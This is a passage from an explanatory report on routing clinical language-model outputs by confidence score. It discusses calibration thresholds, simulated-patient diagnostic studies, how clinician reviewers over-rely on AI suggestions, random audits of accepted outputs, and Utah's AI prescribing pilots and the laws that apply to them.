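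Ashby and colleagues suggest that token probabilities are poorly calibrated, and that repeated answers capture meaning more directly. The second explanation is more convincing, because a conformal threshold depends on the order of the scores, and inflating every score in the same way would not change the result. Poor calibration does harm only when it differs between cases and puts them in the wrong order.

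The comparison is limited because it draws on results from separate papers with different models and data splits, and because about 60% of the tasks had a fixed list of answers. Across all 106 studies, only 19% of the models tested were closed, and none came from Anthropic.

The advantage of repeated sampling can also be small. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) combined the frequency of each sampled answer with two other measures of agreement. On trivia questions with Llama 2 13B and a permitted error rate of 20%, their sets averaged 2.19 answers, against 2.25 for a standard method using token probabilities. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, with a permitted rate of 35%, their sets were larger (5.33 answers against 4.61). Repeated sampling may not be worthwhile for such a gain when token probabilities are available. But these results suggest that a hospital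 whose API does not supply them loses little by calibrating a score based on repeated answers.

### When to reset the threshold

A threshold is valid only for the combination of model, prompt and patients that produced the calibration set. If any of these changes, the old and new cases are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer applies.

In Shrestha and Kim's results, the threshold for findings that were definitely present was 0.5 for Llama 4 and 0.998 for GPT-4.1. A hospital that switched from Llama 4 to GPT-4.1 and kept the threshold of 0.5 would accept nearly every entity, and about 17% of the accepted entities would be wrong instead of fewer than 10%. A new prompt can shift the scores as much as a new model can, since Kim and Kang found that the same answer could score very differently depending on the text before it. Changing the decoding settings or which tokens count toward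 the score can have the same effect.

A change in the mix of patients is harder to notice because nothing in the software changes. Suppose that at some threshold the system accepts 70% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and these rates stay the same while the cases get harder.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs, of 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Accepted and correct | 630 | 490 |
| Accepted and wrong | 10 | 30 |
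| Error rate among accepted outputs | 1.6% | 5.8% |

The score ranks outputs as well as before, and the Youden index would still give the same threshold. But the error rate among accepted outputs has more than tripled. This could happen if a hospital opened a specialist clinic, or used a system tested on common illnesses in an emergency department that sees rarer ones.

Some methods try to correct for such changes without new labels by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Ashby and colleagues describe one that converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then trains a classifier to tell old prompts from new. The correction is only as good as that classifier. It also assumes that similar cases have similar errors, so it can't correct for a switch to a new model.

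The labels a hospital collects during normal use aren't enough to detect the problem, because clinicians review only the deferred outputs. To find out whether the threshold still works, the hospital also has to send them a random sample of accepted outputs. If the system accepts 300 outputs a week and clinicians check 30 of them, it takes ten weeks to reach the 299 needed to show an error rate below 1%. The hospital could detect a sudden change in coverage much sooner, because measuring coverage requires no labels. Such a change would be a good reason to send every output to clinicians until the hospital has recalibrated. Stable coverage doesn't guarantee that the threshold still works. Coverage fell from 64% to 52% in the example above, but it could stay the same if a model became more confident and less accurate at the same time.

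## Testing a routing rule on simulated patients

The study that Zhang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in September 2026 appears to be the fullest test so far of the geometric mean as a routing rule. They compared the token score with sampling consistency on 551 hospital cases, counted the errors each rule would let through, and repeated the test with unreliable patient histories.

### The agent, the patients and the labels

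One language model plays the doctor and another plays the patient. The doctor model asks questions and can request examination findings, blood and urine results, microbiology results and radiology reports. The consultation ends when the doctor model submits a single diagnosis with its reasoning, or after ten turns. The patient model receives only the main complaint, a summary of the history and, where available, a list of medications.

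Zhang and colleagues adapted this system from MIRA, the agent introduced in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. To check whether their simulated patient gave stable answers, the MIRA researchers rephrased the doctor's question at four points in a conversation, then compared each new answer with the original one and with the recorded history.

The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymized records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They cover seven conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and urinary tract infection.

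Two features of the test probably make it easier than real emergency work. The agent reads radiologists' reports instead of looking at images, and a report may name the disease. Some patient histories also disclose the diagnosis. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reused the benchmark but excluded admissions with such histories and kept 437 of the 551 cases.

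For the main analysis, Zhang and colleagues ran GLM-4.5-Air five times on each case and counted the case as correct if most runs gave the right answer. By that standard, the model was right in 499 cases (90.6%) and wrong in 52. The average single run was right 88.4% of the time, which is a fairer baseline for a hospital that runs each case once.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each of the agent's diagnoses matched the one in the hospital record. In 181 cases, physicians first made their own diagnosis without seeing the recorded one or the agent's, then judged whether those two were clinically valid. They found both valid in 148 cases and only the agent's valid in eight.

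The automated judge agreed with the physicians about the agent's diagnosis in 167 of the 181 cases, or 92.3%. Fourteen disagreements are a lot for a study whose main result depends on three errors. But the physicians reviewed extra cases of the less common diseases, including every case of pneumonia, where the models were least accurate, so the judge may well have done better on the full set.

### Scoring the diagnosis and the reasoning

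Zhang and colleagues scored the short diagnosis and the longer reasoning separately. Besides the token score and consistency, they tried two measures of the text: one that falls as the share of hedging words such as "may" or "possible" rises, and the share of words that are clinical terms. The table gives the AUROCs reported for GLM-4.5-Air, all for predicting whether the case was diagnosed correctly.

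| Score | Text scored | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency over five runs | Diagnosis | 0.860 |
| Few hedging words | Reasoning | 0.792 |
| Consistency over five runs | Reasoning | 0.785 |
| Token score | Diagnosis | 0.747 |
| Share of clinical terms | Diagnosis | 0.674 |
| Share of clinical terms | Reasoning | 0.426 |

The gap between consistency and the token score on the diagnosis is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.001, or 0.003 after correction for multiple comparisons). Consistency was also the best score for the diagnosis with the three other local models. Counting hedging words in the reasoning did slightly better than the token score and doesn't require access to probabilities. Reasoning with many clinical terms was, if anything, slightly more likely to be wrong.

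To measure consistency, a small language model called a sentence encoder turns each of the five diagnoses into numbers, and the software averages the similarity of all ten pairs. Suppose four runs give exactly the same diagnosis and the fifth gives one with a similarity of 0.40 to the other four. Six pairs then have a similarity of 1 and four have 0.40, so the consistency is 0.76.

For such a case to reach 0.90, the differing diagnosis would need a similarity of at least 0.75 to the others. A threshold of 0.90 therefore requires a nearly unanimous diagnosis. The rule can also defer a case because the runs worded the same disease differently, or accept a case because two diseases have similar names.

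### The two rules in counts

Zhang and colleagues simulated routing with thresholds of 0.98 for the token score and 0.90 for consistency. The table gives the results as numbers of patients, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from those numbers.

| Rule | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Accepted accuracy | Deferred | Deferred and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 551 | 52 | 90.6% (87.8–92.7%) | 0 | 0 |
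| Token score of at least 0.98 | 124 | 3 | 97.6% (93.1–99.2%) | 427 | 49 |
| Consistency of at least 0.90 | 272 | 3 | 98.9% (96.8–99.6%) | 279 | 49 |

Both rules sent 49 errors to clinicians and let three through, but the token rule deferred 427 cases, 148 more than the consistency rule. A clinician would find an error in about one in nine cases deferred by the token rule, compared with one in six for the consistency rule.

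The accuracy figures, 97.6% and 98.9%, are too uncertain to rank. Their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and one error more or fewer would noticeably change either figure. Even for the consistency rule, the data are compatible with an error rate of 3% among accepted cases.

The counts also treat a deferred error as caught, but sending a case to a clinician doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Bao and colleagues cite a result from the MIRA study in which four physicians worked up 290 of these admissions and diagnosed 77.6% correctly. The agent was right in 230 of the 279 cases that the consistency rule deferred, or 82.4%. This doesn't show that the agent diagnoses better than physicians, because the physicians worked with simulated records and both figures depend on the recorded diagnosis being right.

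In the idw press release *Dresdner Forschende entwickeln lokalen KI-Agenten zur verlässlichen Unterstützung medizinischer Entscheidungen* (2026), Jakob Kather, the study's senior author, calls the aim "selective autonomy". He says such systems should support doctors' decisions and never take them over completely. That is hard to reconcile with the simulated rule, which would leave about half of the diagnoses without review by a clinician.

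### One run instead of five

Zhang and colleagues averaged their token scores over five runs, so their results do not show how well the score from a single run would perform. If one run scores 0.99 and the other four score 0.85, the average is 0.88 and the system defers the case, but a hospital that ran the model once and got 0.99 would accept it. The AUROC of 0.747 is therefore for a score that takes as much computation as consistency.

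In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the token score from one run on the same 551 cases with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. They compared the scores at equal coverage, which avoids the main difficulty in comparing a threshold of 0.98 on one scale with 0.90 on another.

An accuracy–coverage curve makes this comparison at every threshold by plotting the accuracy of accepted diagnoses against coverage as the threshold falls. All curves for the same set of diagnoses end at the model's overall accuracy when coverage reaches 100%. An uninformative score gives a roughly flat line at that level. With a good score, accuracy stays high until coverage is large.

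Qwen3.5-4B was right in 84.0% of cases overall. The table shows the curves at 50% coverage, with errors calculated from the published percentages.

| Score | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score, one run | 275 | 28 | 89.8% |
| Consistency, five runs | 276 | 3 | 98.9% |

At this coverage, the token score let through about nine times as many errors. It did not reach 98% accuracy on accepted cases at any coverage level tested, whereas consistency could accept 61% of cases at that standard. Qiu and colleagues used a weaker model and a higher temperature than Zhang and colleagues, so the results don't isolate the effect of averaging. But they suggest that the token score is a poor basis for routing when a hospital runs each case only once.

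### Whether five runs are worth the cost

Five runs used about five times as many tokens as one. Zhang and colleagues also tried three and ten runs, keeping the threshold at 0.90.

| Runs per case | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 285 | 7 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 272 | 3 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 255 | 1 | 99.6% |

Increasing the number of runs from three to five avoided four errors and required 1,102 more consultations, about 276 per error avoided. Increasing it from five to ten avoided two more errors and required another 2,755 consultations, about 1,378 per error avoided. Some of the improvement came from accepting fewer cases, which a stricter threshold could also have achieved.

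Whether the cost matters depends on where the model runs. The consistency rule sent clinicians 148 fewer cases to review than the token rule did. Even if the token score had needed only one run, the consistency rule would have required 2,204 more consultations, or about 15 for each review avoided. Bao and colleagues put the price of one consultation with this agent at between 3.8 and 14.6 cents, depending on the model, so 15 would cost between $0.56 and $2.19. That is probably less than the cost of a clinician's time for one review.

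Computing capacity and waiting time limit how many consultations a hospital can run on its own hardware. In Bao and colleagues' tests, one consultation took a median of 92 to 100 seconds, so five in a row would take about eight minutes. Qiu and colleagues argue that local systems can typically run only one consultation per case.

Instead, they propose using token probabilities to measure how sufficient the collected findings are for a diagnosis. After a single consultation, the software shows the model only those findings, without the diagnosis or the reasoning. The model rates their sufficiency on a five-level scale. The score is calculated from the probabilities of the five levels, corrected for the model's general preference for some levels over others. In the top-scoring half of the 551 cases, 98.9% of diagnoses were correct, the same as with five-run consistency.

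The new score did less well on 599 cases of acute abdominal pain, where 96.7% of the top-scoring half were correct, compared with 99.0% for consistency. This is because the method hides the diagnosis, so it cannot detect a wrong conclusion drawn from good evidence. For one patient with gallstones, the first run diagnosed biliary colic (pain from gallstones without inflammation), while the other four correctly diagnosed acute cholecystitis. The findings were sufficient for a diagnosis, so the case scored high and the system accepted the first run's wrong answer.

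### What happens when the history is unreliable

In the stress test, Zhang and colleagues removed the main complaint and the history from the patient model's instructions. The patient model then made up symptoms that were often incomplete or inconsistent. The doctor model could still request the real test results, so it had to weigh them against the made-up symptoms.

The number of correct diagnoses fell from 499 to 387, or from 90.6% to 70.2%. The agent got 123 cases wrong that it had previously diagnosed correctly, and it corrected 11 earlier errors. Consistency also fell sharply, but the token score fell only slightly. For the 29 pneumonia cases, the token score rose and stayed above 0.90.

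Wrong diagnoses still tended to score lower than right ones, so the AUROCs were broadly stable, and the AUROC for consistency rose slightly to 0.875. But there were now three times as many errors for a fixed threshold to catch.

With the full history, the token rule accepted 121 of the 499 correct diagnoses and three of the 52 wrong ones. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the rule would accept the same shares of correct and wrong diagnoses after the history was removed.

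| | Full history | No reliable history |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 499 | 387 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 52 | 164 |
| Accepted and correct | 121 | 94 |
| Accepted and wrong | 3 | 9 |
| Error rate among accepted | 2.4% | about 9% |

The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from three errors, and the small drop in the token score would have lowered the estimate somewhat. A useful score has to fall far enough that the threshold defers many more cases.

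Bao and colleagues report a confidence score that led their agent, Decision2Care, to accept fewer cases when information was missing or misleading. The agent mostly uses Jev, the model that returns a probability for each option on a list. When they withheld the history, the agent's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%, but it also accepted only 35.1% of cases instead of 49.7%, and 97.5% of those it accepted were correct. In a harsher test, they replaced the decisive results with normal findings. Accuracy fell to 22.2% and the agent accepted only 4.2% of cases, but about one in six of the accepted diagnoses was wrong, so accepting far fewer cases does not make the accepted ones safe.

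### Using both scores together

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the cases into a grid by token score and consistency. Where consistency was high, accuracy was 99% to 100% regardless of the token score. The token score helped mainly with less consistent cases, so a hospital that already runs each case five times would gain little by adding it to the rule for accepting diagnoses. The score might still help decide which deferred cases a clinician should see first.

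In the grid, cases with high token scores but low consistency contained a disproportionate share of the errors. This is a problem for the two-stage rule, which uses less compute because it never resamples cases with high token scores.

### Harder cases and repeated errors

All 551 cases come from one hospital, so Zhang and colleagues also tested their agent on VivaBench, a set of 990 cases drawn from published case reports in ten specialties. Qwen-3.5 diagnosed 72.2% correctly under a lenient standard that also credits accepted alternative diagnoses. Consistency was again the best score, but its AUROC was only 0.719. The highest accuracy on accepted cases was 89.9%, at 32.0% coverage. Even after deferring about two-thirds of the cases, the agent was wrong on the rest about as often as it had been on the seven common diseases without routing.

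Qiu and colleagues had similar trouble on 274 VivaBench cases. Even when a much stronger cloud model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, played the doctor, only 86.1% of the top-scoring half were correct. The small model was wrong every time in 31 of the 225 cases that had five complete runs. In 23 of those, it gave five different wrong diagnoses. A consistency score could detect that disagreement, but cases where the model repeats the same mistake are dangerous because the score could miss them.

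Some apparent mistakes of this kind come from the labels. In one of the 551 cases, the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, inflammation of a small pouch of fat on the colon, as the radiology report indicated. The hospital's coding system had no code for that condition, so the record listed diverticulitis. In another case, the agent diagnosed pancreatitis and the reference diagnosis was cholecystitis, but the patient's full record listed both.

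Physicians also reviewed ten VivaBench cases with high consistency and a wrong diagnosis. In several, the agent identified the immediate problem, but the reference diagnosis was its cause, which doctors established only later. For example, it diagnosed acute pericarditis in a patient who later turned out to have tuberculosis. Others were real errors, in which the agent settled on a familiar explanation and overlooked the finding that ruled it out. It attributed one patient's high calcium to multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the cause was an overactive parathyroid gland.

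Missing evidence can produce the same kind of error. Qiu and colleagues had the model identify the type of liver cancer from the records of 181 patients. In the half of cases with the highest scores on their evidence measure, 98.9% of diagnoses were correct with the full records, 94.5% without the radiologists' conclusions and 84.6% without any imaging results. Several of the accepted errors persisted across five runs.

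### Thresholds in other settings

The consistency score depends on the sentence encoder as well as the diagnoses, so a score of 0.90 has no fixed meaning. At a threshold of 0.85, the system accepted 62.6% of the 551 cases with the encoder that Zhang and colleagues normally used and 73.9% with another encoder, BGE. The system was no more accurate on the cases it accepted with BGE. Changing the temperature also changed how many cases the system accepted.

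Zhang and colleagues chose their thresholds from a grid set in advance and treated the results as descriptive, without a separate set of test cases. Bao and colleagues applied the 0.90 threshold to three other models on 546 admissions, most of them from the same benchmark. The rule accepted 54.9% to 62.8% of cases, and 96.0% to 98.4% of those were correct. The original figures were 49.4% and 98.9%, so the rule became more permissive and somewhat less accurate with each of the other models. (Two of Zhang's co-authors, including Kather, also worked on this study.)

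Qiu and colleagues instead fixed the coverage at 50% in advance, set the threshold on 300 calibration cases and tested it on the rest. They accepted a rule only if the lower confidence limit for its accuracy was at least 95%. Otherwise, they used five-run consistency or full review. Across 200 random splits of the 551 cases, the chosen rule met the target on the test cases 99% of the time. When they instead searched the calibration cases for the threshold with the highest coverage, the resulting rule met the target much less often.

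### Older patients

Diagnoses were less accurate for older patients than for younger adults, both on the 551 cases and on a larger set of 2,400 abdominal cases. Differences between men and women were smaller. An exploratory analysis at a fixed consistency threshold suggested the same pattern, so routing may not remove the age gap.

As with the drug labels, the overall error rate could hide such a problem. If 50 of the 272 accepted patients were over 80 and all three errors occurred in that group, its error rate would be 6%, but the overall rate would still be 1.1%. Older patients are also more likely to be seriously harmed by a wrong diagnosis.

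The cause is unclear. Older patients may have had diseases that were harder to diagnose or more complicated records, or the model may be biased. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could change only the age in a record and see whether the diagnosis changes. Whatever the cause, a hospital would need to know the error rate among its older patients.

### What a routing test should report

*Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation* (2025) evaluates agents at several required levels of reliability instead of one. Its own agent did well against the alternatives, but under very strict requirements its scores fell to 3.27% and 2.24% on two sets of hospital records. A single favorable threshold would have concealed that. A study of a routing rule should report at least the following:

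- the number of right and wrong outputs among both accepted and deferred cases, with confidence intervals and the accuracy without routing
- the full accuracy–coverage curve, so that readers can compare scores at the same coverage
- how many runs went into each score, and how many runs the system needed per correctly accepted case
- which cases the researchers used to choose the threshold, and the results on cases they kept apart
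- coverage and accepted accuracy, as well as AUROC, when evidence is missing or false
- results by disease and age group, including the number of accepted errors in each
- a clinician's review of every accepted error and of a random sample of accepted outputs that the automated judge marked correct
- how the system handled missing scores, since even Qiu and colleagues had a valid token score for only 550 of the 551 cases

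## The review step in clinical practice

Clinicians may still miss errors in the outputs a system sends them for review, and staff may trust the other outputs more because the system didn't flag them. Both problems depend on how people behave, so tests on old cases with known answers cannot measure them.

### How often reviewers miss errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked primary care doctors to edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The study was small, as between 13 and 15 doctors failed to fix the errors properly, which implies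 about 20 participants.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. For one group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course did not fully protect them from the errors.

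The largest effects come from an older mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion correct | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
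|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, more senior residents were much less prone to over-reliance (odds ratio 0.09). This suggests that training helps, but the simulation included only 20 residents.

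Reviewers of deferred outputs might do better than these figures suggest, because the deferral serves as a warning. The warning has less effect if most deferred outputs turn out to be correct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, which is a concern for summaries of long records. It also reports that explanations do not consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

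Clinicians can also reject correct outputs. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found that people distrust and override algorithms, with the strongest effect among highly trained experts. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. In a trial of 58 physicians described in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), the model alone did better overall than physicians using it, but the physicians did better in about a third of cases.

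### Outputs that nobody flagged

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result from over-reliance on AI. A clinician makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an omission error by failing to act because the AI did not prompt them to.

Routing by confidence could encourage omission errors. If a hospital's software marks doubtful summaries in yellow, a nurse may assume that an unmarked summary is complete, even when it leaves out a penicillin allergy. The token score does not measure completeness, and no clinician has reviewed the summary. Labeling every accepted output "not reviewed by a clinician" would at least make the lack of review clear.

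### Telling reviewers how reliable an output is

A hospital also has to decide what to show the reviewer alongside a deferred output. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several options with 272 US adults recruited online, who were not clinicians. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, a task the researchers chose partly because, unlike medical diagnosis, it needs no expertise.

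Each participant made 40 predictions. Four groups saw predictions from a conventional classifier that was right 80% of the time, and three of those groups also saw information about its reliability.

| Information shown | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence score | 82.5% |
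| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Stating the AI's accuracy for similar people significantly improved decisions compared with having no AI, as did showing its confidence score, but stating its overall accuracy did not. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article for physicians by some of the same researchers, recommends information about similar earlier cases. Its abstract does not mention that the confidence score helped at least as much.

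The evidence for either is weak. The gain from similar cases was 3.5 percentage points, or between one and two more correct answers out of 40. The difference between that group and the one shown only overall accuracy was 1.9 points, about the size of the standard errors in the study, so it could easily be chance. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Participants learned after every prediction whether they had been right, which clinicians rarely do.

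More worryingly, people who saw a confidence score were more likely to follow the classifier's wrong predictions when the score was high than people who saw only the prediction. They were less likely to follow wrong predictions when the score was low. Information about similar people had the same two effects. A high score shown next to an accepted output might therefore make its errors harder to notice. The researchers selected the cases so that half of the wrong predictions came with high confidence.

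*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested similar information on abstract visual puzzles. People who saw the AI's probabilities recovered from 37.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for people who saw written explanations. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (P = 0.055).

None of this settles what to show a physician, but a reviewer may find accuracy on similar cases easier to interpret than a token score of 0.93. In Shrestha and Kim's X-ray reports, the software could have shown the reviewer that only 30.5% of the model's "uncertain" findings had been correct. The hospital needs enough checked cases of each kind to calculate such figures, and the software should indicate when there are none. Maximin Lange, a researcher interviewed by Managed Healthcare Executive, describes models that gave unfamiliar patients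 the same confidence score as textbook cases.

### Reviews per error found

Suppose a hospital's model writes 1,000 outputs a day, 5% of them are wrong, and the confidence score flags 80% of the wrong outputs (its sensitivity) and 20% of the correct ones (its false-alarm rate) for review. Clinicians then review 230 outputs a day, 40 wrong and 190 correct, which is about six reviews for each wrong output they receive. The other ten wrong outputs are accepted without review.

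The number of reviews per error actually *found* also depends on the reviewers. The table compares this example with three variations.

| Error rate and selection | Reviews per day | Wrong outputs among them | Reviews per error found, if reviewers catch all | If they catch 80% | If they catch one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, 20% false alarms | 230 | 40 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| 5% wrong, 40% false alarms | 420 | 40 | 11 | 13 | 32 |
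| 1% wrong, 20% false alarms | 206 | 8 | 26 | 32 | 77 |
| 5% wrong, random selection | 230 | 11.5 | 20 | 25 | 60 |

A more accurate model hardly reduces the workload here. When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the number of reviews falls only from 230 to 206, because most of them were false alarms. But a reviewer now sees a wrong output once in 26 reviews instead of once in six, which may make it harder to stay alert. The hospital could lower the threshold, but a larger share of the errors would then go unreviewed.

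The last column uses the catch rate from the study of patient messages. At that rate, clinicians would correct only 13 of the 50 daily errors. They would miss another 27, and the system would accept the remaining ten. Even a score that deferred every error would raise the number corrected only to 17. With the original score, reviewers who caught 80% of the errors sent to them would correct 32. In this example, the hospital would gain far more from better reviewing than from a better score.

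Reviewing 230 outputs also takes nearly ten hours a day at the 2.5 minutes needed for an admission note, and 27 hours at the seven minutes needed to read a primary care record. Corrections take more time. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations with patients, which found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and could increase editing work.

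### Why accepted outputs need random audits

If clinicians review only the outputs that the system defers to them, they cannot find the errors in the outputs it accepts. In the example, the hospital's records would look the same whether the system had accepted 10 errors or 100.

The hospital also cannot rely on staff to report problems. Yuksel (2025) describes a language model built into the electronic record system of a European university hospital. After a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it over five months. Users gave less feedback than during the pilot, which Yuksel takes as a reason to add automated monitoring.

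A random audit of accepted outputs lets the hospital estimate the score's sensitivity, which it cannot calculate from the deferred outputs alone. Suppose clinicians check 77 of the 770 accepted outputs each day, chosen at random. After 20 days they have checked 1,540 and, if they catch every error, found about 20. The estimated error rate among accepted outputs is then 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 2.0%. Since the audit covered a tenth of the accepted outputs, the system probably accepted about 200 errors in that time. It deferred 800 errors over the same period, so the score's estimated sensitivity is 80%.

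The audit will underestimate the error rate if reviewers miss errors, however. If they caught only a third of the errors, they would find about seven and put the error rate at under 0.5%. There are two fairly simple precautions. The software can mix the accepted outputs being audited with deferred ones, without labeling either, so that reviewers don't read the accepted ones less carefully. The hospital can also plant known errors in some test outputs, as in the trial with GPT-4o, and measure how many the reviewers find. It would have to keep the test outputs out of patients' records.

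An audit of accepted outputs mainly measures errors and prevents few of them. A 10% sample misses about nine in ten of the errors, and reviewers may find the others only after someone has acted on them.

### Systems in use

No hospital appears to have published an account of routing outputs by token probability in routine care. Vendors may do this without disclosing it, but the evidence for the method comes from retrospective tests and simulations. Yuksel's abstract does not mention a confidence score, although the hospital ran Qwen3-235B on its own machines and could in principle have recorded the token probabilities.

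Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, outline a workflow that sends extracted data to a human reviewer for reasons such as low confidence, a failed format check or a record unlike those the system was designed for. They present it as an example of what an institution could do, not as a system in use. They list over-reliance and reviewer fatigue as its main risks and recommend recording review times and correction rates.

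### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has approved AI systems that make prescribing decisions, and the amount of review there depends mainly on how many patients a system has treated. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports on a system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the three stages:

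1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, every day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not cover severe acne. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real cases.

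Reviewing everyone at first gives the state an error rate that does not depend on a confidence score. But with only 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% even if the physicians found no errors. In the third stage, a doubtful prescription is no more likely to be reviewed than an obvious one, unless the sample favors doubtful cases.

An earlier pilot, for prescription renewals, combines staged review with routing. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review decisions before renewal for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, then to review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. At every stage, the system must also send a physician any case that is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. The agreement's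 description of these clinical triggers does not mention token probabilities. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. In early data reported by TechTarget, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician.

The agreement requires the company to report how often physicians agreed with both approvals and denials. A hospital would need the same figures for accepted and deferred outputs. However, the early results came from a small sample and Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and the state has started an independent review. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter of concern about the pilot that 11 of the state medical board's 14 members signed in April.

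In a third pilot, by a company called Legion, the AI passes only if physicians agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The first stage allows four disagreements, so a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still have about a 13% chance of passing it, though it would probably fail the second stage. A larger concern is that physicians who see the AI's decision before making their own may agree too readily, as the radiologists did. The test would be fairer if some physicians decided without seeing the AI's decision.

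### What the law requires

Utah can waive its own rules for these pilots but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device, whether it needed review by the US Food and Drug Administration, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from its rules on medical devices. Among other conditions, the software must be for health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. A diagnosis deferred to a clinician could meet the review condition if the clinician sees the evidence behind it. An accepted diagnosis that is used without a clinician reading it would be much harder to fit under the exemption.

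In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. They must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy. As adopted in 2024, the act applied these duties to AI in regulated medical devices only from August 2027. The EU's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. This right could cover some accepted outputs. Neither the AI Act's two articles nor the American exemption requires a confidence score for each output.
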